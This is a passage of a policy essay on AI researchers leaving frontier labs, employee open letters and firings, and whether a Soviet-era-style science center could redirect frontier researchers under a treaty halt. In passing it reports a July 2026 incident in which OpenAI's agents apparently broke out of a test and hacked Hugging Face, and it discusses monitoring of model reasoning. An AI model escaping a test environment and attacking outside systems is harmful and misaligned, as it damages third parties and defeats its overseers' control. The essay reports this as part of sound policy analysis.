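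These figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff, and concern about safety is only one possible reason to move. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public. Some had joined to do open-ended science and ended up building products. DeepMind also made it harder to publish. Thirteen of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have now left, so turnover on this scale can break up a team, but nobody has published a similar count for the labs' safety teams.

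Companies' grades on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have not clearly tracked staff moves. OpenAI's grade rose from D+ to C+ in the year after it lost much of its Superalignment team, while Meta hired heavily from better-graded labs in the summer of 2025 and still had a D that December. But the index depends largely on what companies publish, so a company could lose its best safety researchers and still raise its grade by publishing more about its policies. The index's criteria also changed between editions.

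### Meta's offers

Meta's 2025 hiring drive tested whether very high pay could draw researchers away from companies with a stronger reputation for safety. Mark Zuckerberg often approached people himself, and Sam Altman said Meta was offering some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. According to a leaked list of 44 people in Meta's new superintelligence lab, about 40 percent had come from OpenAI and 20 percent from DeepMind.

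Amodei refused to match these offers. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that employees were staying anyway. Refusing may leave a company with staff who care more about the mission, because the people who care most about money leave. Anthropic's retention is consistent with this, but the soaring value of its shares also gave people a financial reason to stay.

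Anthropic may no longer attract mainly people who care about its mission. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Amodei has warned his staff that more and more people are joining for money instead. Anthropic's growth makes this more serious. If its research and engineering staff really grow by 152 percent a year, about 60 percent of them joined within the past year, even if nobody leaves. A company can therefore lose its safety culture through hiring, even if it keeps nearly all of the people who created that culture.

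It is hard to tell whether Meta's recruits brought safety habits with them. By July 2026 Meta had a director of alignment and risk, and researchers with "preparedness" in their job titles, which is OpenAI's word for work on catastrophic risks. This suggests some borrowing, but Meta could have learned the word from OpenAI's published framework. A job title also doesn't show whether its holder can delay a release.

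### The departures of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several people responsible for safeguards resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

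OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team that month, less than a year and a half after setting it up. It had already dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and a team on readiness for advanced AI that October. Members of a closed team may stay at the company. Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, was still at OpenAI in July. But each closure separates people who knew one another's work, and a new team has to build influence with managers again.

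The most influential resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), he joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned that September, afraid that AI research was starting to slip out of human control. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. He told her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

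Coxon's case fits Hirschman's point about incomplete exits. Someone unhappy with safety at OpenAI could move to Anthropic, but someone unhappy with Anthropic had no obviously more careful frontier lab to join. Coxon took his complaint to the public instead, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's departure made it easier for a critic still inside the company to speak.

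Within days of Coxon's resignation, the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits both Coxon and the executives with the surge in public attention. Coxon can't have been the only cause, since Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a pause. His resignation clearly changed the public debate, but there is no comparable evidence yet that it changed how Anthropic trains or tests models.

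Former staff can also work on safety from outside. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that labs should operate like nuclear plants. Others have founded independent auditors such as AVERI. Unlike people who only resign and speak out, an auditor's staff can apply what they learned in one lab to several, but only if the labs let them in.

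Eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind gave New York Magazine different reasons for leaving. 虎嗅网 reports that some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better elsewhere. They had known about the dangers when they joined, but had since lost trust in the companies' leaders. Employees described managers who listened, promised to change and then did nothing. Eight people who agreed to an interview can't represent everyone who left, and satisfied employees had less reason to talk to a reporter.

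### Three researchers who stayed

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

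ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. OpenAI has not published what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

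Korbak and Balesni also offer a rare chance to trace a safety norm into a company along with the people who held it. In 2025, when Korbak worked for Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni for the evaluation group Apollo Research, they led a paper urging developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it. They then joined OpenAI and kept working toward that goal. OpenAI had promised to preserve this kind of monitoring, so it had at least formally adopted the norm, but the norm's best-known advocates there were at the company for little more than a year.

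The three researchers said that the way OpenAI talked about the firings had discouraged open disagreement at the company. If so, the damage could be much larger than the loss of three people, because colleagues who see critics lose their jobs may keep quiet or leave.

### Speaking together

A single critic is easier to dismiss than a thousand. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading American labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

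The statement addressed a problem that staff can't solve by changing employers. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. If cautious researchers leave a lab that refuses to slow down, that lab may go a little slower while another goes faster. An agreement that binds every lab would avoid this.

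*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. About a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed, and they made up nearly half of the list, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. This is the best available evidence that worried people are concentrated at Anthropic, but it is imperfect because Amodei and several co-founders had signed, which made signing safe for their employees.

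Support from company leaders also makes the statement less useful as a measure of pressure from rank-and-file staff. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Still, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, chose to sign anonymously despite their leaders' support. Coxon and Wang signed by name. Six weeks later Coxon had resigned, and OpenAI fired Wang about three weeks after that.

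In an earlier open letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just penalized Anthropic for refusing to allow its AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway, though it said the terms ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

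The most sought-after researchers have extra influence because they are scarce. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes that change to what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi adds that executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, so the extent of the researchers' influence is uncertain.

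This influence may fade as AI systems take over more of the researchers' work. Restrictions on changing jobs would also weaken it, because a threat to leave for a rival is credible only if the researcher can leave.

### New safety teams

Leaders of American technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump in September 2026, The Straits Times reported. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams by December 31.

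Training new safety researchers takes time, so the companies may be tempted to retitle existing staff as safety researchers, or to recruit from one another and from outside evaluators. Hiring from a rival's safety team moves caution from one company to another without increasing the total, though by the earlier arithmetic it could still help if the new employer had almost none. Hiring from the evaluators could leave the companies with more safety staff but no independent evaluators to check them.

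The number of safety staff will also be a poor measure of compliance. The Superalignment team had famous leaders and a public promise of computing power, but it still lost the argument over resources. A better test would be whether a team has its own budget and can delay a release.

### Do norms survive a change of institution?

Even a well-placed safety team depends partly on whether other researchers feel responsible for what they build. Gerber and Ball surveyed 602 Russian scientists on two related norms, about a decade after the collapse of the Soviet system that had trained most of them. Seventy-one percent agreed that scientists have a duty to serve Russia's interests, and 65 percent agreed that they are responsible for how others use their work.

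Agreement was weaker when the questions mentioned money. Half of the scientists said that in a society "where money rules everything," it was unrealistic to expect them to worry about how clients use their results, and 37 percent disagreed. In earlier discussions with Russian physicists, two of four groups had rejected the idea of responsibility outright. One compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever the client pays for.

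Younger scientists held both norms less strongly, even after the analysis allowed for income, job and success in winning grants. Gerber and Ball think this is because Soviet schools and institutes had taught a duty to the nation and nothing in the new Russia replaced them. That is plausible, but they had no earlier survey to compare with, so the same pattern could appear if people feel more responsible as they get older.

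The survey only partly supports the fear that commercial success corrupts. Scientists who had started businesses felt less duty to Russia but more responsibility for how others use their work. Managers also felt more responsible than other scientists did. Amodei's concern about recruits who come for the money may therefore be less serious than it sounds, if the company gives them real responsibility and teaches them what it expects. Russian state institutes are very different from a rich AI company, so this is only weak evidence. But it suggests that a lab growing as fast as Anthropic can't rely on the founders' example, because most of its staff never worked with them when the company was small.

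### Do norms cross borders?

Chinese developers have made some of the same written commitments as American developers. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined American companies in promising to manage severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments on safety teams and adversarial testing. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds much like those of American labs.

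Practice seems to lag behind the promises. The December 2025 AI Safety Index gave DeepSeek and Z.ai each a D, up from an F in July, and gave Alibaba a D−. The index may underrate companies whose safety work consists mostly of following Chinese content and security regulations, or that publish little about their safety work in English.

Researchers who returned to China from the West are prominent in the meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss AI risks. Andrew Yao, who left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Microsoft executive, have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Years abroad probably made these conversations easier, since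 the returnees already spoke English and knew many of the other participants.

Similar meetings mattered in the Cold War. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces how Soviet scientists who met American colleagues at the Pugwash conferences carried arguments against missile defenses back to their government. He used Soviet archives and interviews to follow an idea from a meeting to a policy. Nobody has done this for AI in China. The participants in the AI dialogues are also mostly professors, who don't decide when DeepSeek or Moonshot releases a model.

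No one has shown that an engineer returning from an American lab made a Chinese lab more careful. Few returnees seem to have worked in a frontier lab long enough to learn its safety routines, and those who did could sincerely care about safety and still think it most important that China not fall behind. Among the Russian scientists, duty to the nation and responsibility for how others use one's work were only weakly correlated (0.25).

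## Would a science center for AI researchers work?

Moving to another company or country doesn't reliably make a researcher's work safer. Governments could also pay frontier researchers to work on something else, as they did with Soviet weapons experts. The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's draft treaty, which would stop most frontier AI research, and cites the ISTC as a precedent for dealing with the people who used to do that research.

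### Moscow then, San Francisco now

The ISTC helped people whose employers could no longer pay them properly. Frontier AI researchers are rarely in that position. They change jobs for shares, computing power or more interesting problems, or because they have lost trust in their managers, so a modest grant offers little of what they want.

Soviet weapons work also took place at known institutes, so donors could start from a list of sites and ask the host government which staff qualified. AI is an open profession, which makes the relevant researchers harder to identify. Most of the 25,000 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference have probably never worked on a frontier model, while some of the most important engineers publish nothing. The companies know who ran their largest training runs, but would hesitate to share a list that recruiters could use to hire those people away.

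Russia accepted the ISTC when it needed the money, and the donors mostly agreed on the center's purpose. The Moscow Times reported that by 2011 the United States and the European Union were each paying about a third of the center's project costs, with Canada, Norway, Japan and South Korea paying the rest. Today the United States and China each see the other as their main worry in AI, and neither needs the other's money. Each would probably suspect that a center funded by the other was meant to recruit its researchers.

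Perhaps the most important difference is legal. Nearly every government wanted to stop Soviet bomb designers from working for Libya, but a researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI, or even California for Beijing, is usually just taking a job. According to Adriaan van der Meer, the ISTC's director in 2011, 85 percent of Soviet scientists had worked in military laboratories, and the center helped create a civilian research community almost from scratch. Frontier AI is already mostly civilian. Until governments agree on which AI research is off limits, a center would have no clearly defined work to steer researchers away from.

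### The price of 1,000 researchers

The ISTC's grants averaged roughly $11,000 per scientist. Anthropic's average compensation in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $1.28 million a year per employee. That average includes sales staff, so frontier researchers probably cost more. Even at the average, 1,000 researchers would cost $1.28 billion a year. That is more than the $850 million the ISTC awarded in 17 years, although the ISTC's total would be larger after adjusting for inflation. The most famous researchers cost far more. Meta's reported six-year offer to Andrew Tulloch would pay for nearly 200 average Anthropic employees over the same period.

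Governments could afford $1.28 billion a year, but they couldn't outbid AI companies. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81 billion. That would pay the same 1,000 people for 63 years. The ISTC couldn't outbid Iran either, but most of its scientists wanted to stay where they were, whereas a center for AI researchers would ask people to leave jobs they like.

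Money alone would therefore mostly attract people who already wanted to leave. Researchers willing to work for anyone would turn down the lower pay. Someone like Jacob Coxon, who gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic, might accept a fraction of his old pay, but he was never likely to work for a reckless developer. Paying more people like him to quit would also leave the labs with fewer cautious staff.

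A science center would cost much less if governments stopped frontier development. Labs pay researchers so much because of what they expect to gain from the next model, so a ban on building it would sharply reduce market salaries. If $300,000 a year were then enough for each researcher, supporting 1,000 would cost $300 million a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and all of them would cost $1.5 billion a year at that rate.

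### Who would need a center?

A negotiated halt is the closest match to the 1990s, because it would put skilled people out of work and give governments a shared reason to care where they went. Some of the 5,000 would still have work, because MIRI's draft would let companies go on selling existing models and would encourage specialized AI for fields like medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling. Many engineers could move to that work without help. The harder cases are people who specialize in making general models more capable, because they may want to continue that research somewhere else.

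The failure of one large lab probably wouldn't require a center. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft promised jobs to all the company's employees within days, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to follow him there. Rivals would be just as quick to hire the staff of a bankrupt lab. A crash that hit every lab at once would be different, because a foreign government with money could then hire a whole team, with its shared know-how. An emergency fund could keep 500 people on Anthropic's average pay for six months for about $320 million. But the fund would also need to secure the failed lab's model weights and experiment logs, which could be worth more to a buyer than the staff.

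AI may also displace researchers without any treaty or crash. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The share of the company's technical openings for junior staff fell, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. These hiring changes are not evidence of layoffs, but they suggest that junior researchers would lose work first.

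Researchers displaced by AI would be the easiest for a center to hire and the least useful to keep away from a rival. If AI systems can do a researcher's old job, a rival with similar systems doesn't need her. Her knowledge of unpublished results would still have some value, but it would lose that value within a year or so. The few people who direct the AI agents would know far more that a rival could use, and they would still be expensive to hire.

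### What staff would do during a slowdown

Dario Amodei has proposed a much milder restriction than MIRI's halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation instead. Under one of its measures, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

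Research would continue during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, they estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months. Eli Lifland, who works there, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

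In the meantime, staff could test the new model for dangerous abilities, write the risk assessment that Amodei's plan also requires, and answer outside evaluators' questions. The proposal seems to let them use the model for safety research too, so for two or three months safety teams would have better tools than the people working on capability. That could draw some researchers into safety work without a grant, but it would also give managers a reason to relabel capability research as safety research.

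People could also use the time to check what their agents have been doing. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. It has promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude brought AI to a critical level, as he supposes, the waits would total 12 weeks.

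Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to work such as alignment. This reassignment is the closest thing so far to a science center for frontier researchers, and it needed no treaty, public money or list of eligible people. Six weeks of average pay for 100 employees is about $15 million. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the company's shares jumped, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

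People disagree about how much the postponement slows AI development. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland uses a model to estimate that dangerous capabilities are delayed by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. The 100 transfers would be better evidence of a change in priorities if most of those people were still working on alignment a year from now.

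### MIRI's rules for researchers

MIRI's draft would go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so it would have been over the limit.

Limits on computing power alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold could match a present-day run at the upper threshold, which is 100 times higher. A single invention can also bring years of such gains at once, as the transformer did. Article VIII of the draft would therefore restrict research that makes general models more capable or much cheaper to train,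 and would forbid countries from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing the research it bans.

Under Article IX of the full draft, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, punish banned research, and receive reports from anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in adjacent areas, and the researcher's home government could supervise the interview. The officials could also monitor these people's employment status and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Another version of the article, on the website for MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have inspectors track researchers' "employment status and whereabouts." The full draft is less intrusive because it leaves out "and whereabouts."

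The case for monitoring AI researchers is that only a few are important to frontier development. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If a pair of inspectors could do 400 interviews a year, 25 pairs could interview all 5,000 technical staff twice a year. Covering the estimated 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences would take 350 pairs. Both options are affordable. However, MIRI's estimates of how many people to monitor differ by a factor of at least two, since *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) puts the leading companies' technical staff at only 1,000 or 2,000.

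The precedents support a science center less strongly than the arithmetic does. Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but its auditors could check only the days a scientist charged to a project. The ISTC is a better precedent for their other suggestion, paying experts who lose their work. Scher and colleagues also compare the interviews to those conducted by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors may question the operators of nuclear facilities. Those inspectors can check the answers against measurements of nuclear material, but an idea for training a model leaves nothing to measure. A third precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to their own genetic experiments, shows that scientists sometimes accept restraint, though those biologists helped write the rules and expected to continue their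 research safely.

MIRI's draft doesn't mention the precedent of Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private. In March 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted its terms. Iraq turned out to have no active programs for the weapons the inspectors were looking for. Frightened scientists may refuse to talk even when there is nothing to hide, and they could become more afraid if their home government supervises the interviews, as the draft would allow.

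### Liberty and evasion

Under Article IX, a person could be monitored for something that was legal when she did it. "Adjacent areas" is vague, and the treaty's technical body could redefine restricted research later. Scher and colleagues say penalties might have to be severe, and suggest governments consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. China already requires some AI staff to get permission to travel, and a treaty that required it to monitor the same people would make that practice look respectable. A spy or an assassin could also use a shared file on their employment.

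Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse such powers, but argue that superintelligence would be worse for freedom because it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also suggest multilateral oversight, narrow powers and transparency. Their argument is reasonable for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but much less reassuring to a researcher who doubts that it is coming and would lose her privacy either way.

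In his talk, Scher answered a similar objection about freedom of movement by pointing out that the United States already works hard to stop soldiers and intelligence officers from defecting. But soldiers and officers accepted such limits when they joined. Scher also conceded that the US Supreme Court has never settled whether a government may declare research secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

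MIRI is more worried about evasion. Scher called checking a research ban one of the plan's weak points and described his list of methods as "a kitchen sink approach." Large secret projects are easier to catch because more people could report them. As an invented example, if each participant independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 200 people would have about a 2 percent chance of staying secret for the year, while one with 20 people would have a 67 percent chance. Scher and colleagues also expect large efforts to be noticed, and worry about a few researchers with ordinary hardware. The draft's protection and asylum for whistleblowers may therefore be more valuable than its interviews.

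Researchers could also move to a country outside the treaty. MIRI warns in a separate essay that even a few could give such a country "disproportionate capability." It proposes discouraging travel to rogue states, making researchers who help a banned project liable to arrest even if they move abroad, and paying former AI developers to do safer research. These jobs would make the researchers more expensive for a rogue state to hire, as MIRI argues, but not by much. If each of 20 recruits demanded another $500,000 a year, the state would pay another $10 million, which would hold it back far less than its lack of chips.

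All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher warned that once AI systems do most of it, inspectors would need to know whether anyone is using a model for AI development. He expects that to be much harder to check than where people work. This problem is close, since agents at Anthropic already work six hours for every employee hour.

### Four possible designs

A center could offer researchers several things besides a salary, and each would need its own rules.

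| Design | Who would qualify | Measure of success | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid moves into safety research | People who recently helped train a frontier model, as their employer confirms | Share still outside capability work after three years, compared with applicants who narrowly missed a grant | The safety work also makes models more capable |
| Joint safety institute | Specialists acceptable to both governments | Verification methods that both governments adopt | A government sends the wrong people or withdraws |
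| Compute grants | Former frontier staff with an approved project | Results that outsiders can reproduce | Recipients use the chips for capability research |
| Contact programs | Current staff, who keep their jobs | Important facts that visitors learn and the company had not published | Staged visits or leaked secrets |

Paying AI researchers to move into safety research would work best outside the labs. If a government paid 100 safety researchers at a company, the company could spend the money it saved, about $128 million a year at Anthropic's average pay, on capability. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, made a similar complaint about the ISTC. He told The Moscow Times that by supporting weapons institutes, it "probably undid" whatever good it did. Checking employment records would avoid the Energy Department's mistake of paying thousands of people who had not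 claimed any weapons experience.

The harder problem is that safety research can also improve capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came largely from alignment research and then helped make ChatGPT a success. ISTC reviewers could reject a proposal for a rocket that might also launch warheads, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Grants for protecting model weights, testing for dangerous abilities or verifying treaties would be less likely to improve capabilities than grants for new training methods, and would do less to maintain the skills that a halt is meant to let fade.

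**A joint safety institute** would suit topics where the United States and China both gain from sharing what they know, such as how to check a data center's use of its chips without exposing its owner's secrets. MIRI's *Summary*, an outline of the draft treaty, suggests building up to an agreement through secure channels between officials, advance notice of large training runs, and joint tests of verification methods. An institute could run those tests. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward an incident hotline with China, so there is some official contact, though not much.

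The United States and China could each keep their most knowledgeable people away, as Russia did with its military biologists. China could do this by refusing them permission to travel. Russia left the ISTC once it was rich enough to do without it, and the United States and China already are. American support could also collapse because of a partner's other work. Congress objected in 2008 when it learned that some institutes with US funding were also working on Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant. The institute would therefore need both governments to want an agreement before it opened, and could not be expected to persuade them.

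**Compute grants** would offer computing power, which many researchers want and can't afford. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 grants of that size would cost $500 million, not counting electricity and support staff. Sixteen is also the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would allow outside a monitored facility. A center that kept the chips in its own building could log what they did and switch them off, which is more control than the ISTC ever had over how scientists spent their time.

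Sixteen chips are enough for serious research of either kind. In a year they provide about 140,000 chip-hours, enough for 3,500 attempts at tasks of the size used in the TasteVal benchmark. Several of those tasks are about making models better. Logs would show that a recipient was training small models, but reviewers would still have to judge why. The grants also wouldn't cover living expenses, so they would suit someone who left a lab with savings better than a junior engineer who had just lost a job.

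**Contact programs** have the best record from the 1990s, when joint projects got American scientists into formerly secret laboratories. An AI version could start with the evaluators to whom Anthropic now gives roughly the same access as employees, and later add exchanges between countries. Fifty visitors at Anthropic's average pay would cost $64 million a year, and nobody would have to give up a job. The ISTC gave institutes weeks to prepare for its inspectors, so some visits in an AI program should be unannounced.

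The danger is that tacit knowledge spreads through this kind of contact. Soviet institutes had little to learn about weapons from a visiting American biologist, but an engineer from one frontier lab could learn a lot in a month at another. Visitors should therefore come from independent evaluators or governments and accept a paid waiting period before working for a competitor. They would still learn secrets but have less opportunity to use them.

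Of the four, only contact programs make much sense at full scale today. Compute grants could begin as a small trial, while large payments to researchers should wait for a halt or a crash. But preparation has to start earlier, because the ISTC took 15 months to open after its founders signed the agreement. A center planned only after a halt began would miss the months when most people were choosing new jobs. Governments could agree in advance on who would qualify, which work would count as safe, and who would pay. They could also plan a follow-up survey of recipients and rejected applicants as part of the first grants, which would be much easier than tracing people years later.
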